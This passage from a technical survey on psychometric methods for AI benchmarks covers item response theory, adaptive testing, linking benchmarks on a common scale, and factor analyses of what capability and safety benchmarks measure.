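Even a sample of 2,211 models may contain much less information than 2,211 unrelated models would. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which anyone could submit an open model. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many of the leaderboard's entries are slightly retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. The 1,000 leaderboard models that Paquin and Jain used include 869 distinct models, which cover only 50 combinations of base family and size.

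IRT allows two models to have the same proficiency. It does not allow them to share mistakes that their proficiency and the item parameters cannot explain. If they do, a standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each group of related models, and ρ is the correlation between related models' answers to an item after allowing for proficiency. If ρ were 0.5, 1,000 models in 50 groups of 20 would provide only as much information about an item as 95 unrelated models.

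Paquin and Jain call the redundancy harmless for item parameters when there are a thousand models, though they also report their results about models with the duplicates removed. Hardy and colleagues warn that near copies make results look too precise and bias them towards the dominant families. Hardy and colleagues' view is more convincing. If a quarter of the models descend from one base model that gets an item wrong, the item will look harder than it would in a more varied group. The correlation of 0.992 doesn't show that the redundancy is harmless, because random halves of the leaderboard contain the same large families.

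It is hard to measure how much of the models' agreement comes from shared origins, because two unrelated models will often agree by both solving the easy items and failing the hard ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) uses IRT to predict this ordinary agreement and counts only what exceeds it. Item difficulties account for much of the apparent similarity between models. But the estimated difficulties may themselves reflect shared mistakes. If most of the models have the same misconception about an item, the item looks hard, and the misconception no longer shows up as excess agreement.

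The simplest remedy is to remove near copies before calibration, as Land and Bikel did in their search for wrong answer keys. An analyst can also keep every model but resample whole families, drawing them at random with replacement many times and refitting the scale each time. The variation between the results then reflects the number of families rather than the number of models. This method needs a fair number of families, since four allow only 35 different samples.

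*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, has this problem because its 13 models come from four families. Its developers added a family level to the IRT model, so each AI model's proficiency is its family's average plus a deviation. When they left this level out, about 76% of the variation in proficiency still lay between families, compared with about 25% expected for 13 unrelated models sorted into four groups at random. This shows that models in the same family have similar proficiencies, which IRT permits, but it is also a good reason to suspect that they share mistakes.

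On leaderboards for coding agents, rows can be related because they use the same model or the same scaffold, the software around the model. Bulut analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified by splitting the proficiency of each run into three parts:

θ = model effect + scaffold effect + effect of the particular pair

Across all the runs, models accounted for 53% of the variation in proficiency, scaffolds for 38%, and model-scaffold pairs for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate a good model from a good scaffold. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds did overlap, the model's share was 81% and the scaffold's was 14%, though the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Running existing models in each other's scaffolds would help more than adding runs of the same kind.

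### Using the probabilities behind the answers

Another remedy is to get more information from each model. On a multiple-choice item, some models report a probability for every option. A model that gives the right option 95% and one that gives it 40% may both choose it, and the usual scoring gives each one point. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combines these probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong answers in one two-parameter model, an approach called fractional-response IRT.

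θ is still the value at which the expected weighted score equals the actual one, but each answer can now score anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose Model A from the five-item example gave the right options probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Its weighted score would be 2.3 instead of 2, and its θ would rise from 0.14 to 0.34, because it would get partial credit for the two items it missed.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers gave slightly more accurate item parameters than adding 100 more models with right-or-wrong answers. But when they started with 100 models that reported probabilities, adding models with right-or-wrong answers at first made the item parameters less accurate, because the method gives these noisier answers the same weight as the probabilities. The size of the benefit also depends on how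 noisy the probabilities are, and the researchers chose that noise level rather than estimating it from real models.

The method assumes that both kinds of data have the same average for a given proficiency and item, which can easily be false. For example, if a model assigns a 60% probability to the right option on every item, its average probability is 60%, but its accuracy is 100% if it always picks the most likely option.

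Takayama and Shimizu found this problem when they combined MMLU results for 6,544 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had probabilities, and HELM, which had right-or-wrong answers. For the 22 models in both sources, the HELM answers tended to give higher proficiency scores. Most of the overall gap disappeared when they converted the probabilities into right and wrong answers, which suggests that the scoring format was the main cause. A ranking that mixes the two formats could favour models with only right-or-wrong answers.

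Probabilities can also be a poor measure of a model's knowledge. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which tests cultural knowledge in different languages, right-or-wrong scores predicted held-out answers better than a different IRT model that used probabilities. Many developers don't release these probabilities, and models that reason before answering don't have a simple one. The method is therefore most useful for open models that answer immediately and least useful for the strongest current models.

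### Average performance or proficiency

Accurate item parameters would not settle whether θ or percentage correct is the better measure of capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that the two scores reflect different definitions of capability. Percentage correct treats capability as average performance on a set of questions that all count equally. θ treats it as a latent trait that produces the answers, and its value depends on the IRT model. Models A and B each solved three of five items, so they are equally capable under the first definition, but their scores under the second are 0.14 and 1.69 when the two-parameter model is used.

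Jo and Wilson compared the definitions on seven open models and eight language and reasoning tasks, with several wordings of each question. The rankings were generally consistent, but IRT sometimes separated models whose percentages were close. One Qwen model was as accurate at recognising sarcasm as at checking whether any word in a list belongs to a category. Its proficiency score was lower for sarcasm, which Jo and Wilson attribute to that task's easier questions.

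This example compares one AI model on two sets of questions, and in that case even the one-parameter model can turn equal percentages into different scores. The comparison is also meaningful only if the difficulties of both tasks are on a common scale. Otherwise, a higher score on one task may only reflect which AI models were used to set its scale, much as ENEM scores depended on how other candidates did in each subject.

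They also tried defining capability as a set of separate skills. One version assumed that a model needed social reasoning to recommend films. When they added world knowledge as another possible reason for failing that task, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, although the answers had not changed. A list of skills depends on the researcher's theory of which skills each question requires, though it may look more informative than a single score.

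The best argument for proficiency is that people usually want to know more than how a model did on one set of questions. With accurate item parameters, θ predicts performance on other items from the same scale, including harder ones. It also gives less weight to items that measure the trait poorly, some of which are faulty. Researchers need a score like this to track progress while the questions change, because the percentage correct will fall when the test gets harder even if the models stay the same.

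A less convincing argument is that proficiency can separate models with nearly perfect scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a benchmark on which 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95 but proficiencies from 1.19 to 6.06. The logistic curve produces much of this spread by itself. If all items have a = 1 and b = 0, going from 95% to 99% correct raises θ by 1.65, about as much as going from 50% to 84%. Standard errors are also largest at the top of the scale, so a wide range of proficiencies doesn't show that the order of the models is reliable.

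Percentage correct is the right score when the items represent the work that the model will do and every failure matters equally. Suppose a company wants to know what share of next year's customer requests each of two models will handle, so it tests both on 500 requests drawn at random from last year's. Percentage correct estimates that share directly, provided that customers keep asking for similar things, and it requires no IRT model and no answers from other models. Discrimination weights would make the estimate worse. A common type of request might get a low weight because success on it has little to do with success on the rest, but the company still has to handle it. If some failures matter more than others, the company should weight each request by how much failing it matters.

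This argument is weaker for most public benchmarks. Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew any items at random, so it is often unclear what their average scores represent. But a calibration on a dozen related models may be no better. In that case, the percentage is at least easy to check, and it doesn't change when someone adds another model to the leaderboard.

The two definitions often lead to almost the same ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, the two-parameter model fitted better than the one-parameter model, which ranks runs by percentage correct when all of them take the same tasks. The two models' proficiency scores still had a correlation of 0.995. But the runs solved from 0.4% to 79.2% of the tasks, and over such a wide range the correlation can be this high even if the models order the top few runs differently.

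Neither definition accounts for the effects of wording. Under both, a model's mistakes are assumed to be random once its capability is taken into account, but a small change of wording can shift a model's answers systematically. A benchmark usually has one version of each question, often from the same group of writers, so these shifts may not average out. Jo and Wilson recommend testing several wordings. They also ask evaluators to state which definition of capability they use and, where feasible, to check whether their conclusions hold under another.

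## Comparable scores from shorter tests and from different tests

Developers rarely run every model on every item. They stop testing old models, skip expensive benchmarks and choose which results to publish, so the response matrix has empty cells. A model's percentage correct then depends partly on which items it was tested on. In the invented example below, 100 hard items have a difficulty of 1.5, 100 easy items have a difficulty of −1.5, and every item has a discrimination of 1.

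| | True proficiency | Hard items correct | Easy items correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 | 62% | not tested |
| Model Y | 0 | not tested | 82% |
| Model Z | 0.5 | 27% | 88% |

Model Y scored 20 percentage points higher than Model X, but X is far more proficient and would get about 97% of the easy items right.

With results for X and Y alone, nobody could correct the mistake. We could add 5 to Y's proficiency and to the difficulty of every easy item, and the predicted percentages would stay the same. Model Z makes a comparison possible because it took both sets. In the one-parameter model, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer equals θ − b. Z's log-odds are −1 on the hard items and 2 on the easy ones, so the hard items are 3 units harder. X's log-odds are 0.5 and Y's are 1.5, which gives:

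θ(X) − θ(Y) = 0.5 − 1.5 + 3 = 2

Psychometricians call this linking. Shared items can link tests just as a shared test taker can. If X and Y had both answered some of the same items, their results on those items would show how far apart the two models are. When each model gets a random sample from one pool of items, even the percentages are comparable, apart from sampling error.

The estimated difference of 2 has a standard error of about 0.5. More than half of the estimate's variance comes from Z's answers, and testing X and Y on more items would not reduce that share of the error. If Z had memorised some of the easy items and scored 98% on the easy items overall, the hard items would look 4.9 units harder than the easy ones, and X's estimated lead would grow from 2 to 3.9.

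### A simulation of incomplete matrices

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulates four kinds of evaluation to test how often averages give the wrong order. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and true orders, where 1 means they are identical.

| Simulated evaluation | Cells filled | Average score | Two-parameter IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
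| Drugs in hospitals | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the security example, one weak product faced only easy attacks such as port scans, while the best product faced mostly hard ones such as ransomware. The third-best product had the highest average.

Kang then varied the share of empty cells from 0% to 70% and the range of item difficulties from 0.5 to 5 units, in 150 combinations. When the empty cells tended to fall on either the easy or the hard items, the correlation fell as low as 0.24 for averages but stayed at 0.993 or above for IRT. When the empty cells were random, the correlation for averages never fell below 0.77. Empty cells therefore distort averages most when they are related to difficulty, as they would be if companies published only their good results.

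The success of IRT is much less informative than the failure of averaging, because Kang generated the answers from the same two-parameter model that he then fitted. He acknowledges that this favours IRT and that real evaluations may not follow the model. Each simulated system also attempted every item it took between 100 and 1,000 times, whereas a typical benchmark records one answer. Kang also made sure that every system took at least two items and that every item was taken by at least three systems, so there was always some overlap to link the systems.

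### Fixed short forms

Evaluators can also leave cells empty on purpose, to save money. The simplest way is to choose a small set of items once and give it to every model. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated scores on MMLU's roughly 14,000 items from 100 selected ones. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, reduced six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858, using answers from over 5,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They proceeded in four steps:

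1. Remove items that nearly every model got right, along with items unrelated to the total score.
2. Draw many random subsets of each benchmark, and keep 350 items that predict the full score well.
3. Fit IRT models to these items, and keep the ones that give the most information at different levels of proficiency.
4. Fit a curve that converts results on the short form into a score on the full benchmark.

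For models left out of the fitting, the typical error was 1.24 percentage points on a single benchmark and 0.58 points on the average of all six. The six short forms average 143 items, and a plain percentage from that many random items has a standard error of about 3.8 points for a model that gets 70% right.

Careful selection of items may explain little of this gain. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 items per new model. The simplest method averaged the scores on a random sample of items. Using regression to predict the full score from the random sample reduced the error by 37%. The best of the older methods, which combines IRT with item clustering, reduced it by 30%.

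These results are for new models that resemble the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the methods to weaker models and used them on stronger ones, most did no better than averaging scores on a random sample of items. A regression might learn from weak models that a model that solves ten particular items usually gets 60% of the benchmark right. A much stronger model also solves those ten items but may get 90% right. The average of a random sample doesn't depend on patterns learned from earlier models.

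*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same problem on seven datasets when the top 30% of models are treated as the new ones. In both studies, the exception was a method that predicts the answers to the untested items and then corrects the prediction using its errors on the tested ones, though Zhang and colleagues found its gains modest. Metabench's small errors were measured on a random tenth of the leaderboard's models, so they don't show how accurately it would score a new model that beats all the others.

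### Adaptive testing

A fixed short form also gives weak and strong models the same items, many of which will be too hard for one or too easy for the other. An adaptive test chooses items for each model as it goes along:

1. Start with a provisional θ, such as the average of the calibration group.
2. Calculate the information that each unused item gives at this θ, and ask the item with the most.
3. Estimate θ again from all the answers so far.
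4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the test reaches a set length or the standard error is small enough.

On the five-item test from earlier, with difficulties from −1 to 1, discriminations from 0.5 to 2, and a standard normal prior, Item 4 gives the most information at θ = 0 (0.49), ahead of Item 5 (0.42). If the model gets Item 4 right, the most probable θ rises to 0.66 and Item 5 comes next. A right answer to Item 5 would raise the estimate to 1.20, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.37. After the wrong answer, the standard error is about 0.67. The three remaining items would reduce it only to about 0.62 if the estimate stayed at 0.37, so an evaluator could reasonably stop.

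The percentage correct on an adaptive test is a poor measure of a model's proficiency. If the items are equally discriminating and the pool is large, the procedure keeps choosing items that the model has about an even chance of solving, so weak and strong models both end up near 50% correct and only the proficiency score can distinguish them.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried this method on models in training. Developers test a model repeatedly during training, which is expensive, and the best items for testing it change as it improves. The researchers calibrated the two-parameter model separately on each of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, using 102 models. They left out fine-tuned and merged models to avoid clusters of near copies. They then tested 61 to 94 saved versions, called checkpoints, of each of six other models.

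They measured validity using pairs of benchmarks meant to test the same ability, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. They ranked each checkpoint by its score on one benchmark and by its percentage correct on the other. A smaller distance between the two ranks indicates higher validity. To measure variance, they added up all the rises and falls in the score between neighbouring checkpoints and divided the total by the overall change during training. The result is about 1 for a steady rise and higher for a jagged curve.

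| Score | Choice of items | Items per benchmark | Rank distance | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | Random | 100 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| IRT | Random | 100 | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| IRT | Adaptive | 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| IRT | Adaptive | 50 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Percentage correct | All items | All | 9.1 | 23.8 |

Most of the gain in validity came from IRT scoring, and most of the drop in variation came from adaptive selection. The metabench short forms had almost the same rank distance as an adaptive test of equal length (8.7 against 8.6), but over three times the variation (17.9 against 5.5). Adaptive tests also avoided faulty items, because such items tend to have low discrimination. A 100-item MMLU test contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled items when items were selected randomly and 0.01 when they were selected adaptively.

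In the last row of the table, percentage correct varied more on the full benchmarks than on 500 random items (10.2), although more items should mean less noise. This may be because the variation is divided by a model's overall change during training. Small models stay close to guessing on MMLU throughout training, so their overall change is close to zero and the ratio can become very large. A few such cases could dominate the averages. Still, at 100 items, adaptive testing had the lowest variation on every benchmark and for every model, so the improvement is probably real.

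The number of items needed also changed during training. Hofmann and colleagues stopped one test when its standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applies the same procedure to safety benchmarks.

Adaptive testing works poorly for a model stronger than all the models in the calibration group. Items that none of those models solved all receive about the same maximum difficulty, even if some are much harder than others. The test quickly reaches these items, and the calibration then gives no basis for choosing among them or deciding how much credit each should earn. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating regularly with new models. Because the procedure favours items with high estimated discriminations,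 it also favours items whose discriminations were overestimated by chance, a common problem when the calibration group is small.

### When the tests measure different things

An adaptive test could draw on several benchmarks at once, but only if one proficiency score makes sense for all of them. Kipnis and colleagues found a single factor behind their six benchmarks, and that factor had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the total score. Hofmann and colleagues tried one scale for the same benchmarks but gave it up because of its results for a model called Amber. During training, Amber got worse at TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but its estimated proficiency rose. The common scale hid the decline because it gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend.

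*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) reanalyses metabench's 858 items and finds several factors, including quantitative reasoning, everyday procedures and resistance to misconceptions. This is compatible with the single factor that Kipnis and colleagues found. If most models improve in all areas together, a single score will rank them well overall but mislead about a model that improves in one area while getting worse in another.

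### Linking whole benchmarks

The answers to individual items are often unavailable, but total scores are easier to find. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used total scores to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their equation has the same form as the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

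score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a low α, because even weak models solve some of its tasks and strong models still fail others.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To ensure enough overlap, they included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Early and recent models may have no benchmark in common, but a chain of models in between connects them. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

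The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. When the researchers refitted the scale 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. In cross-validation, the equation explained about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough for following progress over years but poor for ranking close competitors, such as the ten best models, which were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

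They also compared capabilities with time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Each additional unit of capability corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long. This is useful outside evidence, but both measures rise over time, and any two steadily rising measures will be correlated.

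The common scale fits some benchmarks badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models had the opposite pattern. If a new benchmark had scores only from Claude models, linking it to the common scale would make it look too easy if it tested coding and too hard if it used images.

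Ho and colleagues describe two problems with using total scores. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence on the results, although it adds no information. The estimated difficulties of new benchmarks are also probably too high. When every model scores close to zero, the scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve and give little information about where its middle should be. The equation ignores guessing.

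### A scale in hours

A capability of 2.65 doesn't tell us what a model can do. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to give such numbers a meaning by linking task difficulty to the time people need. They fitted the two-parameter model to successes and failures on individual tasks from five sources. One was a set of 170 METR tasks with known human completion times, which they used to fit a line:

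ln(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the times, and a task one unit harder took people about 2.26 times as long. Liu and colleagues could then use the models' results alone to estimate how long a new task would take people.

They checked these estimates on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges with recorded solution times. Of the tasks that at least one model solved, 92.3% had an estimate between half and twice the actual time. Two language models consistently overestimated the times when working from the task descriptions. BRIDGE explained only 45% of the variation on Cybench, so it is better at finding the right order of magnitude than at predicting the times of single tasks. The researchers left out the tasks that no model solved because their difficulties would have been unreliable, so the method is least useful for the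 hardest tasks, whose human times would be most informative about future models.

By this measure, the best models of late 2025 could complete tasks about two hours long with a 50% success rate, and this length had doubled about every six months. At an 80% success rate, the length was about 40 minutes.

The link to human time depends on very few models. According to the paper's list of models, only six were tested on both the METR tasks and any of the other tasks, the newest from February 2025. No model was tested on both the METR tasks and GDPval, a benchmark of office and professional work, so the two are linked through models tested on other benchmarks. If the six models were unusually good at the METR tasks, perhaps because of the software used to run them there, all the other tasks would look harder than they are, and their estimated human times would be too long.

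Liu and colleagues tested how BRIDGE handles missing data by removing up to 70% of the recorded results at random. The difficulties estimated from the remaining results still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. But random removal is the easy case in Kang's simulation, and this test wouldn't reveal any bias in the original link. A better check would be to run recent models on the METR tasks and see whether the line stays the same.

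BRIDGE's estimates of how long tasks take people might be wrong, because models can find a task hard for reasons that hardly slow people down, as the chatbots seemed to do with diagrams in the chemistry test. BRIDGE will overestimate the human time for such a task, and the estimate will fall once new models can read the diagram, even though the task has not changed. It can also underestimate the time for long routine work that models find easy.

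The choice of tasks also affects which model comes first. BRIDGE ranked Claude 4.5 Opus above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. Liu and colleagues suspect that the different mix of benchmarks is responsible. Their tasks include a lot of software engineering, where Claude models tend to do better than their overall capability predicts.

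## Testing whether benchmarks measure what their names say

Two benchmarks meant to measure reasoning should rank models in roughly the same order. Psychometricians call this convergent validity. A benchmark meant to measure factual knowledge should rank them somewhat differently, which is called discriminant validity. If it doesn't, there is little reason to name it after a different construct. To check both requirements, researchers need the results of many models on many benchmarks.

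### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two tests may correlate highly because they share a format, even if they measure different attributes. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check for this. Testers measure several attributes, or traits, each by several methods, and arrange the correlations between the tests in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In the invented example below, models take mathematics and history tests, each in multiple-choice and written versions.

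| | Maths, multiple choice | Maths, written | History, multiple choice | History, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | 1 | | | |
| Maths, written | 0.7 | 1 | | |
| History, multiple choice | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | |
| History, written | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

An analyst makes three comparisons:

1. The two versions of each subject correlate at 0.7, so they agree well despite the different formats.
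2. Tests of different subjects correlate at only 0.3 to 0.5, so the subjects are distinguishable.
3. Tests of different subjects correlate at 0.5 if they share a format and at 0.3 if they don't. The gap is the effect of the method.

Suppose 30% of the variance in every score comes from a model's general strength, 40% from the subject, 20% from the format and 10% from random error. Two mathematics tests in different formats would then have a correlation of 0.7, and a mathematics test and a history test in the same format would have a correlation of 0.5. If the subject contributed 20% and the format 40%, the two correlations would be reversed, and mathematics tests in different formats would agree less with each other than with history tests in the same format.

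### Factor analysis

Factor analysis tries to explain a whole table of correlations with a few unobserved variables, called factors. With one factor, the equation for each test is:

score = loading × factor + error

If the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The squared loadings, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, are the shares of each test's variance that the factor explains, or about 65% on average. The analysis goes as follows:

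1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
2. Find the loadings that come closest to reproducing those correlations, first with one factor, then with two, and so on.
3. Choose the number of factors. A common method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more than its counterpart in random data of the same size.
4. Rotate the factors, which means expressing the same solution in a different way so that each benchmark loads mainly on one factor. This doesn't change how well the solution fits.
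5. Name each factor after the benchmarks with the highest loadings.

The factors' names are the analyst's interpretation, and different rules in step 3 can give different numbers of factors. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide in advance which benchmarks load on which factor, then test how well that arrangement fits the data.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied the exploratory method to language models in 2023, using 29 models and 34 tasks from HELM. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that they found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit was poor by the usual standards, as they had expected with so few models. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, loaded on the reasoning factor, a result that later attracted attention.

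### 53 models and 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They evaluated 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. They labelled each benchmark with one of 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias, according to what its creators said it measured.

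The researchers then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the scale. On the other four, scores seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format. One of these, bAbI, had 52 items that asked for a route with two directions, but the researchers' prompt told models to answer in one word. On those items, 47 of the models scored zero.

For the remaining 48, Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks. They also ran a test on the answers to single items, which was possible for 37 benchmarks:

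1. Take two benchmarks and reduce the larger one to the size of the smaller.
2. Hide 20% of the answers.
3. Fit the one-parameter IRT model to the rest twice, once with a single proficiency per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate proficiency for each.
4. Compare how well the two versions predict the hidden answers.

The measure of predictive accuracy was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. If using a separate proficiency for each benchmark raises this chance, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

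| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain from separate proficiencies |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Reasoning benchmarks differed from each other at least as much as they differed from knowledge benchmarks. The rank correlations also showed that, except for summarisation, capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly on average than those with different labels. A developer who reports a "reasoning" score and a "knowledge" score may therefore be reporting nearly the same information twice.

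Part of this may come from how the models were tested. Desai and colleagues allowed only five tokens, a few characters of text, for a multiple-choice answer, so most models could not write out their reasoning on items such as those from the law-school admission test. Reasoning items might look more distinctive if every model could write out its reasoning.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave inconsistent results. The average correlation between them was 0.29 lower than between capability benchmarks with the same label. Results were least consistent among benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text. Random error is unlikely to be the main cause, because a 1,000-item benchmark has a reliability of about 0.92 when models average 70% and their scores have a standard deviation of five points.

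Desai and colleagues also report that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks. The average difference was only 0.04, too small to support much of a conclusion. Even so, these benchmarks did not correlate more with the other safety benchmarks than with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

The large value for refusal and over-refusal does not necessarily mean that they are separate traits. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, and models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on them, with an average correlation of −0.42. A single proficiency in the one-parameter model can't raise success on one benchmark while lowering it on the other. The test would therefore show a large gain from separate proficiencies even if refusal and over-refusal were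 opposite ends of a single trait, unless the researchers reversed one set of scores.

The main findings held in separate analyses of models from before and after October 2024. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38) than among the older ones (0.21).

### Scoring format and the bias benchmarks

Existing benchmarks rarely form a full multitrait-multimethod design, because nobody has written a test of each concept in every format. The bias benchmarks come close, since several have separate scores for race and gender. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues instead found that scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated 0.72 higher on average than scores from different benchmarks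 for the same group. A model's apparent level of gender bias thus depends heavily on which benchmark an evaluator chooses.

They also tested whether shared format or shared concept better predicts how strongly two benchmarks correlate, using benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they defined format only by whether a language model judged the answers, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of shared concept disappeared.

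This comparison can't cleanly separate the two explanations. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a language model as judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did. Dividing the benchmarks by whether they used one is therefore almost the same as dividing them into refusal and everything else. The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench, which ranked models similarly to other multiple-choice benchmarks, but one case is only suggestive. A better experiment would score the same refusal prompts in several formats.

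Replacing the default judge with another model on four benchmarks hardly changed the results, so one judge's quirks don't explain them. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, however, *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders.

Desai and colleagues then returned to BBQ. In one of its items, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also be bad at noticing missing information. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlations with reasoning benchmarks were 0.15 higher in absolute value than its correlations with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). An apparent reduction in bias on BBQ could therefore partly reflect better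 reasoning. Of the bias benchmarks in the study, BBQ accuracy was the only one that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This doesn't prove that BBQ fails to measure bias, because the other bias benchmarks agree so poorly with each other that even a perfect measure might not correlate with them. The result is most convincing when considered with the item, which a model can get wrong for reasons other than bias.

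A similar explanation may apply to DecodingTrust-Fair, in which models use details such as race, gender and education to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. The scoring penalises different predictions for different groups, so a model that knows more about real income inequality may get a worse fairness score. The benchmark did correlate negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was stronger than its correlation with bias benchmarks.

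### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for the structure behind safety scores with factor analysis. For the 134 of their 192 models with complete data, they analysed a separate proficiency score on each of the eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
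|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searching for set phrases |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks provide much the same information. Both had strong negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness.

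The third column shows that the factors match the scoring methods as closely as they match the content. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, like HarmBench, but it was grouped with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark scored by searching for set phrases. Do-Not-Answer also tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it was grouped with TruthfulQA. The "contextual harm" factor might therefore partly reflect models' tendency to use the phrases that the scoring software looks for. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would show how much of the factor structure remains.

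The number of factors is also uncertain, since some criteria favoured three and others two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only the finding of at least two factors as robust, but that is enough to rule out a single safety ability behind these scores.

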